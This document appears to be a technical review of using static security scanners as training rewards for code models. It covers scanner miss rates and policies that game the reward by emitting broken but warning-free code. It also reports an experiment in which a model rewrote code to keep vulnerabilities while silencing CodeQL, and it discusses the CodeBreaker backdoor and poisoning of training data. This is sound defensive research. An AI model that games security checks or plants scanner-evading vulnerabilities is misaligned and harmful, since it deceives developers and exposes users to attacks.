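The format score is 1 for correctly laid-out output. The security score is 2 if the reward model finds no security issues and 0 otherwise. The length score is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 if it is more than 50% shorter or longer. The similarity score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the two programs' syntax trees match.

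A program that passes the security check, keeps a similar length and has a similarity of 0.8 earns 7.6. A vulnerable program of similar length earns 2 if the reward model detects the vulnerability. An empty answer in the correct format counts as secure but earns −3, because the last term multiplies the security score by a negative length score. The largest rewards therefore require both security and an intact program. However, length and structure are only proxies for function. If the original program was wrong, the policy is rewarded for preserving its mistakes.

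Wu, Du and colleagues scored the results with each benchmark's own vulnerability checker instead of the reward model, which makes their security figures more independent than REAL's. Their main measure gives a secure program a score proportional to how well it works and an insecure one zero. Averaged over two benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 32.5% to 35.8%, and the other two models gained 3.5 and 2.0 points. They report an improvement of about 10%, which is correct relative to the starting scores, but the absolute gains are small. When they removed the security term from the reward, the 7B model lost 2.6 of its 3.4 points, so most of the gain came from the reward model's verdicts.

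SecCoderX's much smaller gains can't be compared directly with REAL's, because the two systems were tested on different tasks and only REAL's policy was trained on tasks from the same collections as its test tasks. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation* that reported gains across the field can't be compared because studies use different datasets and analyzers. A fair comparison between rules and a trained model would use each as the reward in the same training setup and score the results with a third check.

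Until someone compares them directly, the choice between a rule-based scanner and a trained model depends on which weaknesses a developer can tolerate. A rule-based scanner can report the line and the rule behind each warning, so a developer can correct a bad rule. A trained model can judge code that no rule covers and does not need library summaries, but when it errs, the developer has no list of rules to inspect.

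### When a clean scan means broken code

Two audits examined earlier methods for making models write secure code. None of these methods trains on a scanner reward, but their designers often judged them by scanner results and either tested functionality on separate tasks or didn't test it at all.

- SVEN adds a learned prefix to the model's input to steer it towards secure code.
- SafeCoder fine-tunes the model on secure and vulnerable examples.
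- CodeGuard+ restricts what the model can write while it is generating code.
- PromSec scans the model's code, repairs it and rewrites the prompt, repeating this until the scanner finds nothing or a limit is reached.

PromSec is the closest of the four to a scanner reward, because it searches directly for code without warnings.

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) audited SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*. They used CodeSecEval, a set of Python tasks whose tests check both function and security, and ran CodeQL and Bandit on the same programs. The percentages below are out of all the programs each method was asked to produce, so a refusal or an empty answer counts as a failure.

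| Method | No CodeQL warning | No Bandit warning | Passes tests for function and security | Does not work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

Tessa's team divides the CodeQL column by the column for tests and concludes that static analyzers overstate security by 7 to 21 times. This ratio doesn't measure missed vulnerabilities, because much of the difference between the columns comes from broken code, which CodeQL has no reason to flag. For PromSec, programs that do not work could account for up to 60 of the 85 points between the two columns. The ratio does show that a clean scan is a poor predictor of usable, secure code.

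In one PromSec failure, the task asked for a function that creates an encryption key. PromSec produced a script that created a suitable key and printed it, but defined no function, so every test failed. A scanner cannot detect that the required function is missing.

The audit also reports a stricter "consensus" score, the share of programs that pass both scanners, a review by GPT-4o and the tests. These figures are unreliable. A model's consensus score cannot be higher than the share of its programs that pass the tests, but SafeCoder's consensus score is 10.2% and only 3.0% of its programs passed the tests.

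The team then changed the wording of the tasks, for example by rewriting comments as a beginner's questions or turning security advice into its opposite. Under these two changes, 1.3% to 4.8% of programs passed the tests, depending on the method. CodeQL still found nothing wrong with more than 99% of PromSec's programs, over 70% of which did not work. In a separate trial with PromSec's original tasks and Bandit as the judge, all nine changes raised PromSec's security score even though they made the instructions worse, so the score was probably measuring something other than security.

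Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, tested all four methods on two large benchmarks, using five open models and two commercial ones. They ran CodeQL, Bandit and a third scanner, Bearer, on every program. They ran functional tests on the same programs, using a language model to write tests for the benchmark that lacked them. When programs had to be both functional and secure to count, many of the methods scored lower than the unmodified model, in some cases by more than half.

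The team looked for cases where a method replaced a working but vulnerable program with one that passed the scanners but no longer worked. With DeepSeek-Coder on one benchmark, SVEN did this to 47% of the working but vulnerable programs and PromSec to 43%. The team read these cases and found that the method had removed the code that caused the warning, along with its functionality, in 92% of PromSec's cases and 75% of SVEN's. Some of the other programs were unrelated to the task or were nonsense, such as one word repeated over and over. CodeGuard+ produced irrelevant code in 13% of its cases.

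On average, applying a method also made 4% of the previously secure programs insecure on one benchmark and 7% on the other. In one example, the original program copied a spreadsheet safely, but the CodeGuard+ version built a shell command from the file names, which allowed command injection.

Both audits used older models, including CodeLlama and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which often failed the tasks even without a security method. Current models would break less code. But the same pattern appears in REAL's own comparisons. On SafeSQL, 86% of the programs that PromSec produced with the 7B model passed the detector, but only 9% passed the functional tests. REAL avoids this failure because its reward and evaluation both require working code.

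Scanners also pass working code that is vulnerable, and functional tests cannot correct that error. Dai's team found that the scanners disagreed widely. CodeQL passed nearly all of the programs on both benchmarks, but for Qwen2.5-Coder on one of them, Bandit passed about 75% and Bearer about 65%. The researchers checked a small random sample of SVEN's programs by hand and found 21 that were vulnerable. Bearer had flagged 9 of the 21, Bandit 3 and CodeQL 2. The sample is too small to establish a miss rate for any of these tools, but it suggests that a policy could earn a perfect security score from CodeQL while most of its vulnerabilities remained.

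## How many vulnerabilities scanners miss

Measuring a scanner's recall requires finding the vulnerabilities without relying on the scanner. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) manually checked 1,080 Python programs from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a far larger sample than Dai's team checked.

GPT-4o wrote ten programs for each of 108 tasks. Each task targeted one type of weakness from the CWE Top 25, a list of the most dangerous types. The model criticised and revised its own code, a method that had produced the most secure code in earlier work. One reviewer checked every program for the target weakness, and a second independently checked one program per task. Their verdicts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 means perfect agreement.

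The reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure and 39% vulnerable. CodeQL passed 80% of the programs as secure and Semgrep passed 60%. Semgrep's total nearly matches the reviewers' only because the 46% of vulnerable programs it missed were offset by a similar number of secure programs it wrongly flagged.

| Rule for flagging a program | Recall | Precision | Vulnerable share of unflagged programs |
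|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL warns | 34% | 67% | 32% |
| Semgrep warns | 54% | 52% | 30% |
| Both warn | 30% | 76% | 32% |
| Either warns | 58% | 50% | 30% |

The paper gives recall and precision for the first three rows, and the other figures are calculated from those. A reward that penalised any program flagged by either scanner would treat 42% of the vulnerable programs as secure and penalise more than a third of the secure ones. A program that passed both scanners would have a 30% chance of being vulnerable, compared with 39% for an unscanned program.

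The paper also states that 61% of CodeQL's verdicts and 65% of Semgrep's matched the reviewers', but its recall and precision figures imply about 68% and 63%. The figures in the table are probably more reliable, because they are consistent with the share of programs each scanner passed.

The sample is also less precise than its size suggests, because the ten programs for each task may share the same flaw. The margin of error for CodeQL's recall is somewhere between about 5 percentage points, if all 1,080 programs were independent, and about 14 points, if the ten programs for each task were identical.

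The reviewers looked only for each task's target weakness. Both scanners often warned about other types of weakness, and nobody checked those warnings, so a program that counts as secure here may be vulnerable in another way. GPT-4o's revisions may also have removed the easier vulnerabilities and left harder ones. In one example, the model had added a safeguard that looked right but was incomplete, and neither scanner flagged the program.

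### Earlier measurements on C, JavaScript and Java

Older studies mostly used human-written code. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022) tested five free analyzers, including CodeQL, and one unnamed commercial analyzer on 192 vulnerabilities from CVE reports, the public records of known security flaws. The vulnerabilities came from 27 open-source projects with 1.15 million lines of code, nearly all of it in C.

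They counted detections in four ways. A vulnerability can affect several functions, so they did one count that required a warning in at least one of those functions and another that required a warning in all of them. They then repeated both counts, accepting only warnings that named the right class of weakness.

| What counts as a detection | Missed by the best single analyzer | Missed by the best combination |
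|---|---|---|
| A warning in at least one affected function | 47% | 30% |
| The same, with the right class of weakness | 70% | 57% |
| A warning in every affected function | 64% | 43% |
| The same, with the right class of weakness | 80% | 69% |

The study's headline range of 47% to 80% therefore describes one tool, the commercial analyzer, under four ways of counting. The other five analyzers missed more. Combinations of analyzers found more vulnerabilities but also flagged roughly 8,000 more of the 55,203 functions (about 15%). Only 223 functions contained any of the 192 vulnerabilities.

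In *Study of JavaScript Static Analysis Tools for Vulnerability Detection in Node.js Packages*, Brito, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) annotated 957 vulnerabilities from the advisory reports of npm, the main public collection of JavaScript libraries, and tested nine tools on them. The three best tools together found up to 57.6% of the vulnerabilities and missed at least 42.4%. Their combined precision was 0.11%, or about one correct warning in 900, though some of the other warnings may have pointed to real vulnerabilities that nobody had reported yet.

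Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *x.js*, note that the dataset also contains inaccurate and incomplete entries and records nothing after 2022. Their replacement dataset has 1,159 vulnerabilities, each confirmed with a working exploit, so it would make future measurements of recall more reliable.

Esposito, Falaschi and Falessi (2024), in *An Extensive Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools*, tested eight tools on the Juliet test suite, a set of short synthetic Java methods written with or without one of 112 types of weakness. The weaknesses were planted, so the researchers already knew where they were. Average recall ranged from 12% to 58% across tools, and average precision from 27% to 100%. Four tools had a median precision of 100% across the types of weakness. The researchers conclude that misses are a bigger problem than false alarms, contrary to the usual complaint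 about static analyzers.

### Recent results on C and C++

The largest recent study suggests that even a modest recall figure can overstate how well a scanner detects vulnerabilities. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) ran three releases of CodeQL, three of Infer (Meta's analyzer) and one configuration of Semgrep on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code from 1,116 projects. Half of the snapshots contained a known vulnerability, and half came from commits that repaired one. A snapshot counted as flagged if the scanner raised at least one relevant warning in the files that the repair changed.

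| Scanner | Vulnerable snapshots flagged (recall) | Repaired snapshots flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2021 | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer, 2024 | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

CodeQL's recall almost tripled between 2021 and 2026, but the rate at which it flagged repaired code rose by nearly as much. Only the 2024 release of Infer flagged vulnerable snapshots clearly more often than repaired ones. Many of the counted detections were therefore probably warnings about something else in the same files. One generic rule produced 63% of Semgrep's counted warnings.

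These results would make a poor training reward. If some of a policy's attempts contained the vulnerability and others contained the repair, most of these scanners would give both kinds about the same average score, so training would do little to steer the policy toward the repair.

Repaired code isn't always secure, so some warnings about it may be correct. Tang's team also changed the rules and the code extraction method along with each CodeQL release, so the table does not isolate the effect of upgrading CodeQL.

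### Matching warnings to vulnerabilities

Much of the disagreement among studies comes from how researchers decide whether a warning refers to a known vulnerability. Tang and colleagues give an example from HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic. CodeQL's 2024 release raised a warning in a vulnerable file, which counted as a detection. But the warning was unrelated to the vulnerability, and it still appeared after the repair, which had changed a different part of the code.

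Matching by line would remove many such coincidences. Tang's team examined the cases where a scanner's score on one project had fallen most between years. In those cases, only 6 of 39 CodeQL warnings and 2 of 620 Infer warnings flagged a line that the repair changed. Because these cases were extreme, the shares in the full set may be higher.

However, line matching can reject correct warnings. Analyzers often mark the place where a vulnerability does damage, while the repair changes the place where it begins. Lipp and colleagues give the example of an XML library function in which the cause is on the third line but the analyzers' correct warnings are all further down.

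Lipp's team matched by function as a compromise. They checked seven of their programs and found that, on average, the cause and the damage were in the same functions for 92% of the vulnerabilities. But a scanner can still score better under function matching by warning often. One that flagged a fifth of all functions at random would "detect" about a fifth of the vulnerabilities that affect a single function. The best combination of analyzers found 17 percentage points more vulnerabilities than the commercial tool alone, but it also flagged 15 points more functions, so some of the gain would have come from chance.

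Requiring a warning to identify the right class of weakness excludes some chance matches. When a warning in just one affected function counted as a detection, this requirement lowered the commercial analyzer's recall from 53% to 30%.

### Synthetic and real code

*RealVuln* (2026) names two suites of artificial programs, Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark, as the most cited tests of these tools. Artificial vulnerabilities are usually easier to find than real ones. Lipp's team explains that benchmark creators typically insert them by changing a single instruction, while real vulnerabilities often depend on more of the program.

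Lipp's team cites an earlier evaluation in which Infer found 79% of the vulnerabilities in four categories of Juliet's synthetic C and C++ code. When the team tested six analyzers on real C programs, Infer was among the three weakest. In Tang's study, Infer's best release had an overall recall of 10.2%. These studies used different releases and ways of counting, so the drop is not entirely due to the difference between synthetic and real code. It is still too large for a developer to assume that a high score on synthetic code will hold on real code.

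Scanners don't always score high on synthetic code, as the Java results show. Earlier evaluations often covered only a few types of weakness that the tools were built to find, whereas Esposito and colleagues included all 112 types in the suite.

### Missing rules and failed rules

A scanner misses every vulnerability of a type for which it has no rule, and it can miss others because its rule does not recognise a particular instance. According to their documentation, the eight Java tools together cover 79 of Juliet's 112 types, but they detected only 38 types even once. The other 74 are made up of 33 that no tool is documented to cover and 41 that at least one tool is documented to cover but none detected.

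Whether researchers count the uncovered types has a large effect on recall. Suppose a test set contains 200 vulnerabilities:

| Types of weakness | Vulnerabilities | Found |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner has a rule and finds at least one | 60 | 48 |
| The scanner has a rule but finds none | 40 | 0 |
| The scanner has no rule | 100 | 0 |

The scanner found 48 of the 200 vulnerabilities, a recall of 24%. If researchers count only vulnerabilities of types for which the scanner has a rule, recall rises to 48/100, or 48%. If they count only those of types that the scanner found at least once, it rises to 48/60, or 80%.

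The Java figures of 12% to 58% use the most generous of these counts. When Esposito's team counted only the vulnerability types each tool actually found, instead of the types it was claimed to cover, one tool's recall rose sixfold and another's more than tripled. The team recommends this count for comparing tools, but it is misleading for a training grader because the model being trained can write types of vulnerabilities that the scanner never finds.

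Better configuration can reduce misses. *CauSec* (Khan, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that raised Semgrep's detections from 26 to 76 of 170 vulnerabilities by editing its configuration, so the default setup caused at least 50 of the original 144 misses. The paper also describes some tools for finding misused cryptography, where developers deliberately suppressed warnings from certain libraries to avoid false alarms.

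A scanner may also fail to analyze some or all of the code. In Lipp's study, CodeQL ran for more than two weeks on one group of programs without producing results, so the researchers counted all 59 of the group's vulnerabilities as misses. Semgrep's failures in Tang's study were less obvious, because every run reported success even though 79% of the cases carried messages about code that Semgrep could not parse or rules that timed out. A training program that checked only whether the scan had finished would give full security credit to code that the scanner had partly skipped.

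### Type of weakness

Even with good rules and a complete scan, analyzers miss some kinds of weakness more often than others. Lipp's test set included 117 vulnerabilities in a class dominated by memory errors, such as reading or writing outside a permitted area. The six analyzers together missed between 32% and 66% of these, depending on how the researchers counted. Two other classes cover badly managed control flow, such as endless loops, and failure to make input or output safe. The analyzers missed 17 of the 19 vulnerabilities in these two classes when a warning had to name the right class, though 19 is a small sample.

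*Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) found that none of the tested tools correctly identified any deadlock, division by zero, buffer overflow or out-of-bounds write.

A scanner's average recall depends on the mix of weaknesses in the test. Suppose a scanner finds 80% of SQL injections and 10% of missing authorization checks. If a test has four injections for every missing check, the scanner's recall is 66%. If the ratio is reversed, recall falls to 24%.

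### How often researchers measure recall

Developers have few miss rates to compare, since only 39 of the 246 papers that Hermann and colleagues surveyed measured recall. The survey covers 347 evaluations and finds that they used custom benchmarks too small for a robust assessment. When a tool's creators choose the test programs, a high score may partly reflect that choice.

One likely reason is that measuring recall takes more work than measuring precision, because a reviewer has to search the unflagged code as well as read the code that the scanner flagged. For the GPT-4o programs, checking CodeQL's precision would have taken about 210 reviews, while measuring its recall required reviewing all 1,080 programs.

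Research on secure code generation often skips this work and relies on a scanner to decide whether code is secure. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed papers from leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight of the nine on code generation used static analyzers to score the code. Some also had people inspect it, but the papers rarely explained how the human and scanner findings differed.

### Which figures apply to model-written programs

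The GPT-4o review is the best guide for training on short Python tasks. It suggests that CodeQL misses about two-thirds of the weaknesses likely to arise in such tasks and that Semgrep misses nearly half. These figures are a reasonable starting estimate for a new project, but they could differ for newer models, which may make different mistakes, and for ordinary programming tasks, which may lead to a different mix of weaknesses.

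The JavaScript result is the next most relevant because the npm dataset includes command injection and path traversal, in which an attacker reaches off-limits files, and both also occur in Python. Many of the affected packages were probably small, since Afonso's team found that the median vulnerable package reported in 2021 and 2022 had about 250 lines, compared with 6,100 in 2026. The best three JavaScript tools found up to 57.6% of vulnerabilities, and CodeQL and Semgrep together found 58% in the GPT-4o programs. The tools and languages differ, so the close match is partly luck, but both results suggest that combined scanners still miss roughly four in ten vulnerabilities.

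The precision of the JavaScript tools was measured on full packages, where known vulnerabilities are rare. It therefore does not apply to the GPT-4o programs, 39% of which were vulnerable.

The C and C++ percentages apply least to short Python programs. Most of the vulnerabilities in Lipp's study were memory-related, and Python's automatic memory management prevents many of these. Analysis is also more likely to fail on a large project than on a single short file. But the C and C++ studies are more relevant than the GPT-4o review to coding agents that work on large C or C++ repositories.

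Recall figures for synthetic Java do not reliably predict recall on model-written code, even though both consist of short pieces. A scanner's documentation can also list types of weakness that the scanner never finds. Before adding a scanner to a reward, developers can run each relevant rule on a few known vulnerabilities and their repaired versions. The policy is unlikely to learn the repair from a rule that flags both versions or neither.

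To measure the actual miss rate, a developer can have experts label a random sample of the policy's own programs, including those the scanner didn't flag. If 39% of the programs are vulnerable, a sample of about 260 from different tasks would contain around 100 vulnerable ones. If the scanner flagged about half of those, the recall estimate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Measuring recall as precisely for each type of weakness would take about 100 vulnerable programs of every type.

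## Rewrites that keep a vulnerability and remove the warning

A recall figure measures how well a scanner detects vulnerabilities as they happen to be written in the test code. Programmers can write the same vulnerability in many ways, and a scanner may flag one version and miss another. Suppose the web shop's developer edits the insecure order function, scans it again and finds that CodeQL's warning has disappeared. The developer may have fixed the flaw, for example by using a parameterized query, but the warning would also disappear if the visitor's text still reached the query by a route that CodeQL does not follow, such as a library call with an incomplete library summary.

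Many repair tools treat a clean second scan as evidence of a fix. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated vulnerability repair, lists several research systems that check a patch by rescanning the program. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes a commercial version in which an AI agent proposes a fix, reruns the original analysis to confirm the warning is gone, and submits the change for human review.

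GitHub also tests its automatic fixes on more than 2,300 warnings from public repositories. According to GitHub's *What is an Application Card?*, these tests check whether the warning has gone, whether new warnings have appeared and whether the repository's own tests still give the same results. A vulnerability that the scanner no longer detects could pass all three checks, because ordinary tests rarely cover hostile input. GitHub spot-checks many of the successful fixes and warns users that a suggested fix may leave the vulnerability in place. A training reward that includes a scanner also relies on a clean scan as evidence that the vulnerability is gone, usually with nobody reviewing the result.

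### The robustness property

To test an analyzer on arbitrary programs, researchers would need to know the right answer for each one. Metamorphic testing avoids this by comparing the analyzer's results on two related programs. Cao and colleagues use it to define a robustness property for taint tracking:

1. An analyzer with a fixed version and fixed settings reports a flow of untrusted data in a program.
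2. Someone rewrites one function along that flow. The rest of the program can use the function as before, and the untrusted data still reaches the dangerous operation unchecked.
3. The analyzer should still report the flow.

If the analyzer no longer reports the flow, it has missed a vulnerability in the rewritten program. It would have missed the same vulnerability if someone had written the program that way from the start.

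Cao's team considers only rewrites that could pass for routine maintenance, because deliberately scrambled code would easily defeat the analyzer and reveal little about normal development. A "silencing rewrite" is one that meets this condition, keeps the vulnerability and removes the warning.

The analyzer's version has to stay fixed because an update can also remove a warning. Tang and colleagues cite a study that ran 114 versions of CodeQL on 3,993 publicly recorded vulnerabilities. In 21 cases, CodeQL stopped detecting a vulnerability after a version change.

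Related tests have found faults in many other analyzers. In *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested six tools for Java and Rust, including Semgrep and Infer. They had GPT-4o produce variants of programs from the tools' own documentation and test suites. A correct analyzer would give the same warnings for a variant that behaved the same as the original, drop the warning for a repaired one, and keep all the existing warnings for one with an extra vulnerability.

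The tests exposed 66 faults: 35 missing warnings, 17 false alarms and 14 crashes. In one false alarm, a Rust analyzer reported a memory error that was no longer there. The tools' developers confirmed or fixed at least 32 of the faults. *StaAgent* (Nnorom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found 64 rules in five Java analyzers that treated equivalent programs differently, but developers had confirmed or fixed only five of these when the paper appeared.

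These studies count faulty rules, and many of their test programs were short examples. They do not show how often rewriting real vulnerable code would remove the warning.

### Testing CodeQL on real vulnerabilities

The use of such rewrites against code models goes back to the CodeBreaker attack, described in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The paper showed that vulnerable code rewritten by a language model could pass scanners and that a model fine-tuned on this code reproduced the flaws. Cao and colleagues did not train a model, but measured how often rewriting alone removes CodeQL's warning.

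They started from the npm dataset in which Brito's team had marked where untrusted data enters each vulnerable package and where it does harm. They selected 259 of these pairs of locations, all from advisories that CodeQL had handled well in the earlier study, and ran a newer release of CodeQL on them. It reported nothing relevant for 14 pairs, and its warnings did not match the marked locations for another 72. They excluded one of the remaining 173 pairs because its code was compressed and unreadable to people.

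That left 172 confirmed flows. Of these, 105 were path traversal, 60 were command injection, and seven were cross-site scripting, in which an attacker makes a web page run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser.

Claude Opus 4.7, a model from Anthropic, then made three separate attempts to rewrite each flow to remove the warning while keeping the vulnerability. It received the warning, including the source, the sink and the path between them, but not CodeQL's rules or library summaries. It could change only one function and got no feedback from CodeQL between attempts.

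Two of the 516 attempts failed to produce a rewrite. One researcher examined the other 514 by hand, tracing whether untrusted data still reached the dangerous operation without an effective safeguard. A second researcher checked every rewrite that appeared to keep the vulnerability and remove the warning, plus a random tenth of the rest. The team therefore probably didn't count a broken or repaired program as a success, but it may have missed some real successes.

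| Type of weakness | Flows | Flows silenced at least once | Valid rewrites | Silencing rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 105 | 33 (31%) | 314 | 53 (17%) |
| Command injection | 60 | 11 (18%) | 179 | 16 (9%) |
| Cross-site scripting | 7 | 1 (14%) | 21 | 1 (5%) |
| All | 172 | 45 (26%) | 514 | 70 (14%) |

At least one of the three attempts removed the warning in 26.2% of the flows, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The expected share was 13.6% with one attempt per flow and 21.1% with two. The third attempt still added five points, so more attempts would probably have removed the warning from more flows.

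Some flows were easier to silence than others. If every attempt had an independent 13.6% chance of success, three attempts per flow would have silenced about 35% of the flows, but they silenced 26%. Further attempts would therefore silence fewer additional flows than they would at a constant 13.6% success rate.

CodeQL sometimes reports several flows in one function, so a rewrite that removes one warning may leave others. In 63 of the 70 cases, no warning from the same rule remained in the rewritten function. The researchers ran only the CodeQL rules for each flow's type of weakness, so a reward that used all of CodeQL's rules might still have penalised some of these programs.

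All the rewrites together cost about $23 in model use, or $0.51 per silenced flow. At that rate, a thousand silenced flows would cost about $500, which is unlikely to stop an attacker. That figure excludes the researchers' time, and an attacker would also need a way to check that each vulnerability had survived.

### Ordinary refactoring kept every warning

The same model also refactored the same functions to make them easier to read and maintain, without being told about the vulnerability, the warning or any analyzer. None of these 516 rewrites removed the CodeQL warning, so the rate is probably below 0.7% of rewrites and 2.2% of flows.

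The ordinary refactorings changed a median of 14 lines, compared with 3 for the silencing rewrites. The size of the edit therefore does not explain the difference, and a reviewer cannot assume that a small edit to flagged code is safe.

The comparison is weaker than 516 attempts would suggest, because the three refactorings of each function were usually much the same. They also came from a language model, so they may not represent the edits that human maintainers make.

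Cao and colleagues interpret the 26.2% as the chance that someone who edits flagged code until the warning clears, with up to three tries, leaves the vulnerability in place. The experiment does not support this because the model was trying to keep the vulnerability, while a developer or repair tool normally tries to remove it. The study did not test what happens when the model sees the warning and tries to fix the code, so it cannot show how often a failed repair clears the CodeQL warning by accident.

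The figure is a better guide to what a deliberate rewriter can achieve. Suppose a scanner flags 40 of 100 vulnerabilities. If rewriting removed the same share of warnings as in this study, about 10 of the 40 would disappear and recall would fall from 40% to 30%. An attacker who could run the scanner and discard the rewrites it flagged would do better.

### Where CodeQL lost the data

In each of the 70 rewrites that removed the warning, the team found a single point where CodeQL stopped following the untrusted data. To confirm the cause, they restored the original code at only that point and ran CodeQL again, and the warning returned every time.

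| Where CodeQL lost the data | Silencing rewrites |
|---|---|
| A library call that CodeQL already models | 64 |
| A library call that CodeQL does not model | 3 |
| CodeQL's core analysis of the program's own code | 3 |

The paper describes all seven gaps it found as lying at the boundary of library modelling, but its own breakdown traces three of the 70 cases to the core analysis. The other 67 involved library calls. CodeQL was much better at following data through the program's own code. Of 189 rewrites that mainly changed how that code stored or passed values, only one removed the warning.

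Most of the failures occurred in calls that already had a library summary. A developer who checked a scanner's coverage by listing the calls without summaries would have found the cause of only 3 of the 70 cases.

One gap in CodeQL accounted for 43 of the 70 cases. If CodeQL's developers fixed it, the success rate could fall to 27 out of 514, or about 5%, although the model might find other ways to suppress warnings about the same flows.

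The researchers used CodeQL 2.22.4 for the main experiment, then reran all the rewrites on 2.27.3, the current release when they wrote the paper. The newer version still passed all 70 silencing rewrites and still flagged the other 444.

### Overlap with other analyzers

A second scanner would help if it caught what CodeQL missed. Cao's team tested the same rewrites, unchanged, on two other JavaScript analyzers, ODGen and njsscan. ODGen also tracks untrusted data, but a different team built it on a different design. njsscan is a pattern-matching scanner built on Semgrep.

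A rewrite can remove an analyzer's warning only if that analyzer flagged the original code. ODGen flagged 93 of the 172 original flows that the team tested, and njsscan flagged 63. The table shows how often each analyzer missed the rewritten versions.

| Analyzer | Missed among rewrites that silenced CodeQL | Missed among rewrites that did not |
|---|---|---|
| ODGen | 32 of 43 (74%) | 57 of 235 (24%) |
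| njsscan | 19 of 33 (58%) | 75 of 155 (48%) |

ODGen was about three times as likely to miss a rewrite that CodeQL had missed as one that CodeQL had caught, although nobody had designed the rewrites with ODGen in mind. But one family of rewrites accounted for 31 of the 32 rewrites that both tools missed, and outside that family ODGen missed only 1 of 7. The two analyzers also lost track of the data for different internal reasons. Independently built tools can therefore fail on the same code, but this result does not establish that they share most of their weaknesses.

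njsscan missed about half of the rewrites whether or not they had silenced CodeQL. Its misses seem to reflect a general sensitivity to changes in the code, which is a plausible weakness in a tool that matches patterns without following data.

All three analyzers had flagged the original code behind 30 of the silencing rewrites. Sixteen of those rewrites (53%, with a plausible range of 36% to 70%) escaped all three tools. Of the other 14, njsscan alone caught nine, ODGen alone caught two, and both caught three. Nearly all of the cases were path traversal.

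The researchers credited each of the two added analyzers with a catch if it reported the right type of weakness anywhere in the rewritten package, even if the warning concerned other code. The true share that escaped may therefore be higher. But the 53% applies only to rewrites that had already evaded CodeQL, so it is not the chance that a random rewrite would pass all three scanners.

### How far the results extend

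All the programs in Cao and colleagues' study were JavaScript packages, and 165 of the 172 flows were path traversal or command injection. The study did not test SQL injection. CodeQL has separate library summaries for each language, so its rate for Python could be higher or lower than 26.2%. Zhang and colleagues found faults in Java and Rust analyzers, so similar rewrites probably exist for other languages, but we can't estimate from those faults how common such rewrites are.

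The researchers call their rates a lower bound because they used one model, allowed it only three attempts and hid CodeQL's library summaries from it. That is reasonable for the flows they tested, since a rewriter with more attempts would probably succeed more often. The rate could still be below 26.2% for other languages or types of weakness.

An attacker preparing training data would face fewer restrictions than the model in the experiment. The attacker could run the scanner after every attempt, read CodeQL's public library summaries, and write a whole program instead of changing one function in an existing package. The planted code would not have to resemble a small maintenance change, although it would still need to look ordinary enough to pass any human review.

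The study provides little evidence on how well such code would survive that review. The researchers judged whether each rewrite looked natural, already knowing whether CodeQL still flagged it, and no package maintainers or other independent reviewers took part. They also checked the vulnerabilities by tracing data through the code and did not build working exploits. Most of the rewritten packages are probably exploitable, since the originals had confirmed vulnerabilities, but running an attack against each would have been stronger evidence.

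## How training responds to vulnerabilities the scanner misses

When a scanner provides the security part of the reward, code with a vulnerability it misses gets the full security score, whether an attacker planned the vulnerability or the policy produced it without an attacker's influence. How often the policy still writes such code after training depends on how often it did so at the start and on what else is rewarded.

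### A worked example

Suppose the reward weighs tests and scanner results equally, as REAL's appears to, and every attempt passes its tests. Secure code and unflagged insecure code then both receive a reward of 1, while flagged insecure code receives 0.5. Suppose also that before training, 50% of the policy's attempts are secure, 40% are insecure and flagged, and 10% are insecure and unflagged. The average reward is 0.8, so flagged code has an advantage of −0.3 and all other code has an advantage of +0.2.

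The table assumes that each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of code by its reward divided by the average reward.

| Rounds of training | Secure | Flagged insecure | Unflagged insecure | All insecure | Scanner's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 67% |
| 2 | 71% | 14% | 14% | 29% | 50% |
| 7 | 83% | 0.5% | 17% | 17% | 3% |
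| Very many | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% | 0% |

Training cuts the insecure share of the policy's output from 50% to 17%. But the scanner flags none of the insecure code that remains, so its recall on that output falls from 80% to zero. A developer who relied on the warnings would think the problem was solved. Recall measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the scanner's recall afterwards.

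The developer could have predicted the 17% from the initial attempts. 60% of them raised no warning, and 10% of all attempts were insecure but unflagged, so one in six unflagged programs was insecure. Training removed the flagged programs and left the rest in the same proportions. Of the GPT-4o programs that Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed, 39% were vulnerable, compared with 32% of those that CodeQL passed. If training with a CodeQL reward had the same effect, it would reduce the share of vulnerable programs by less than a fifth.

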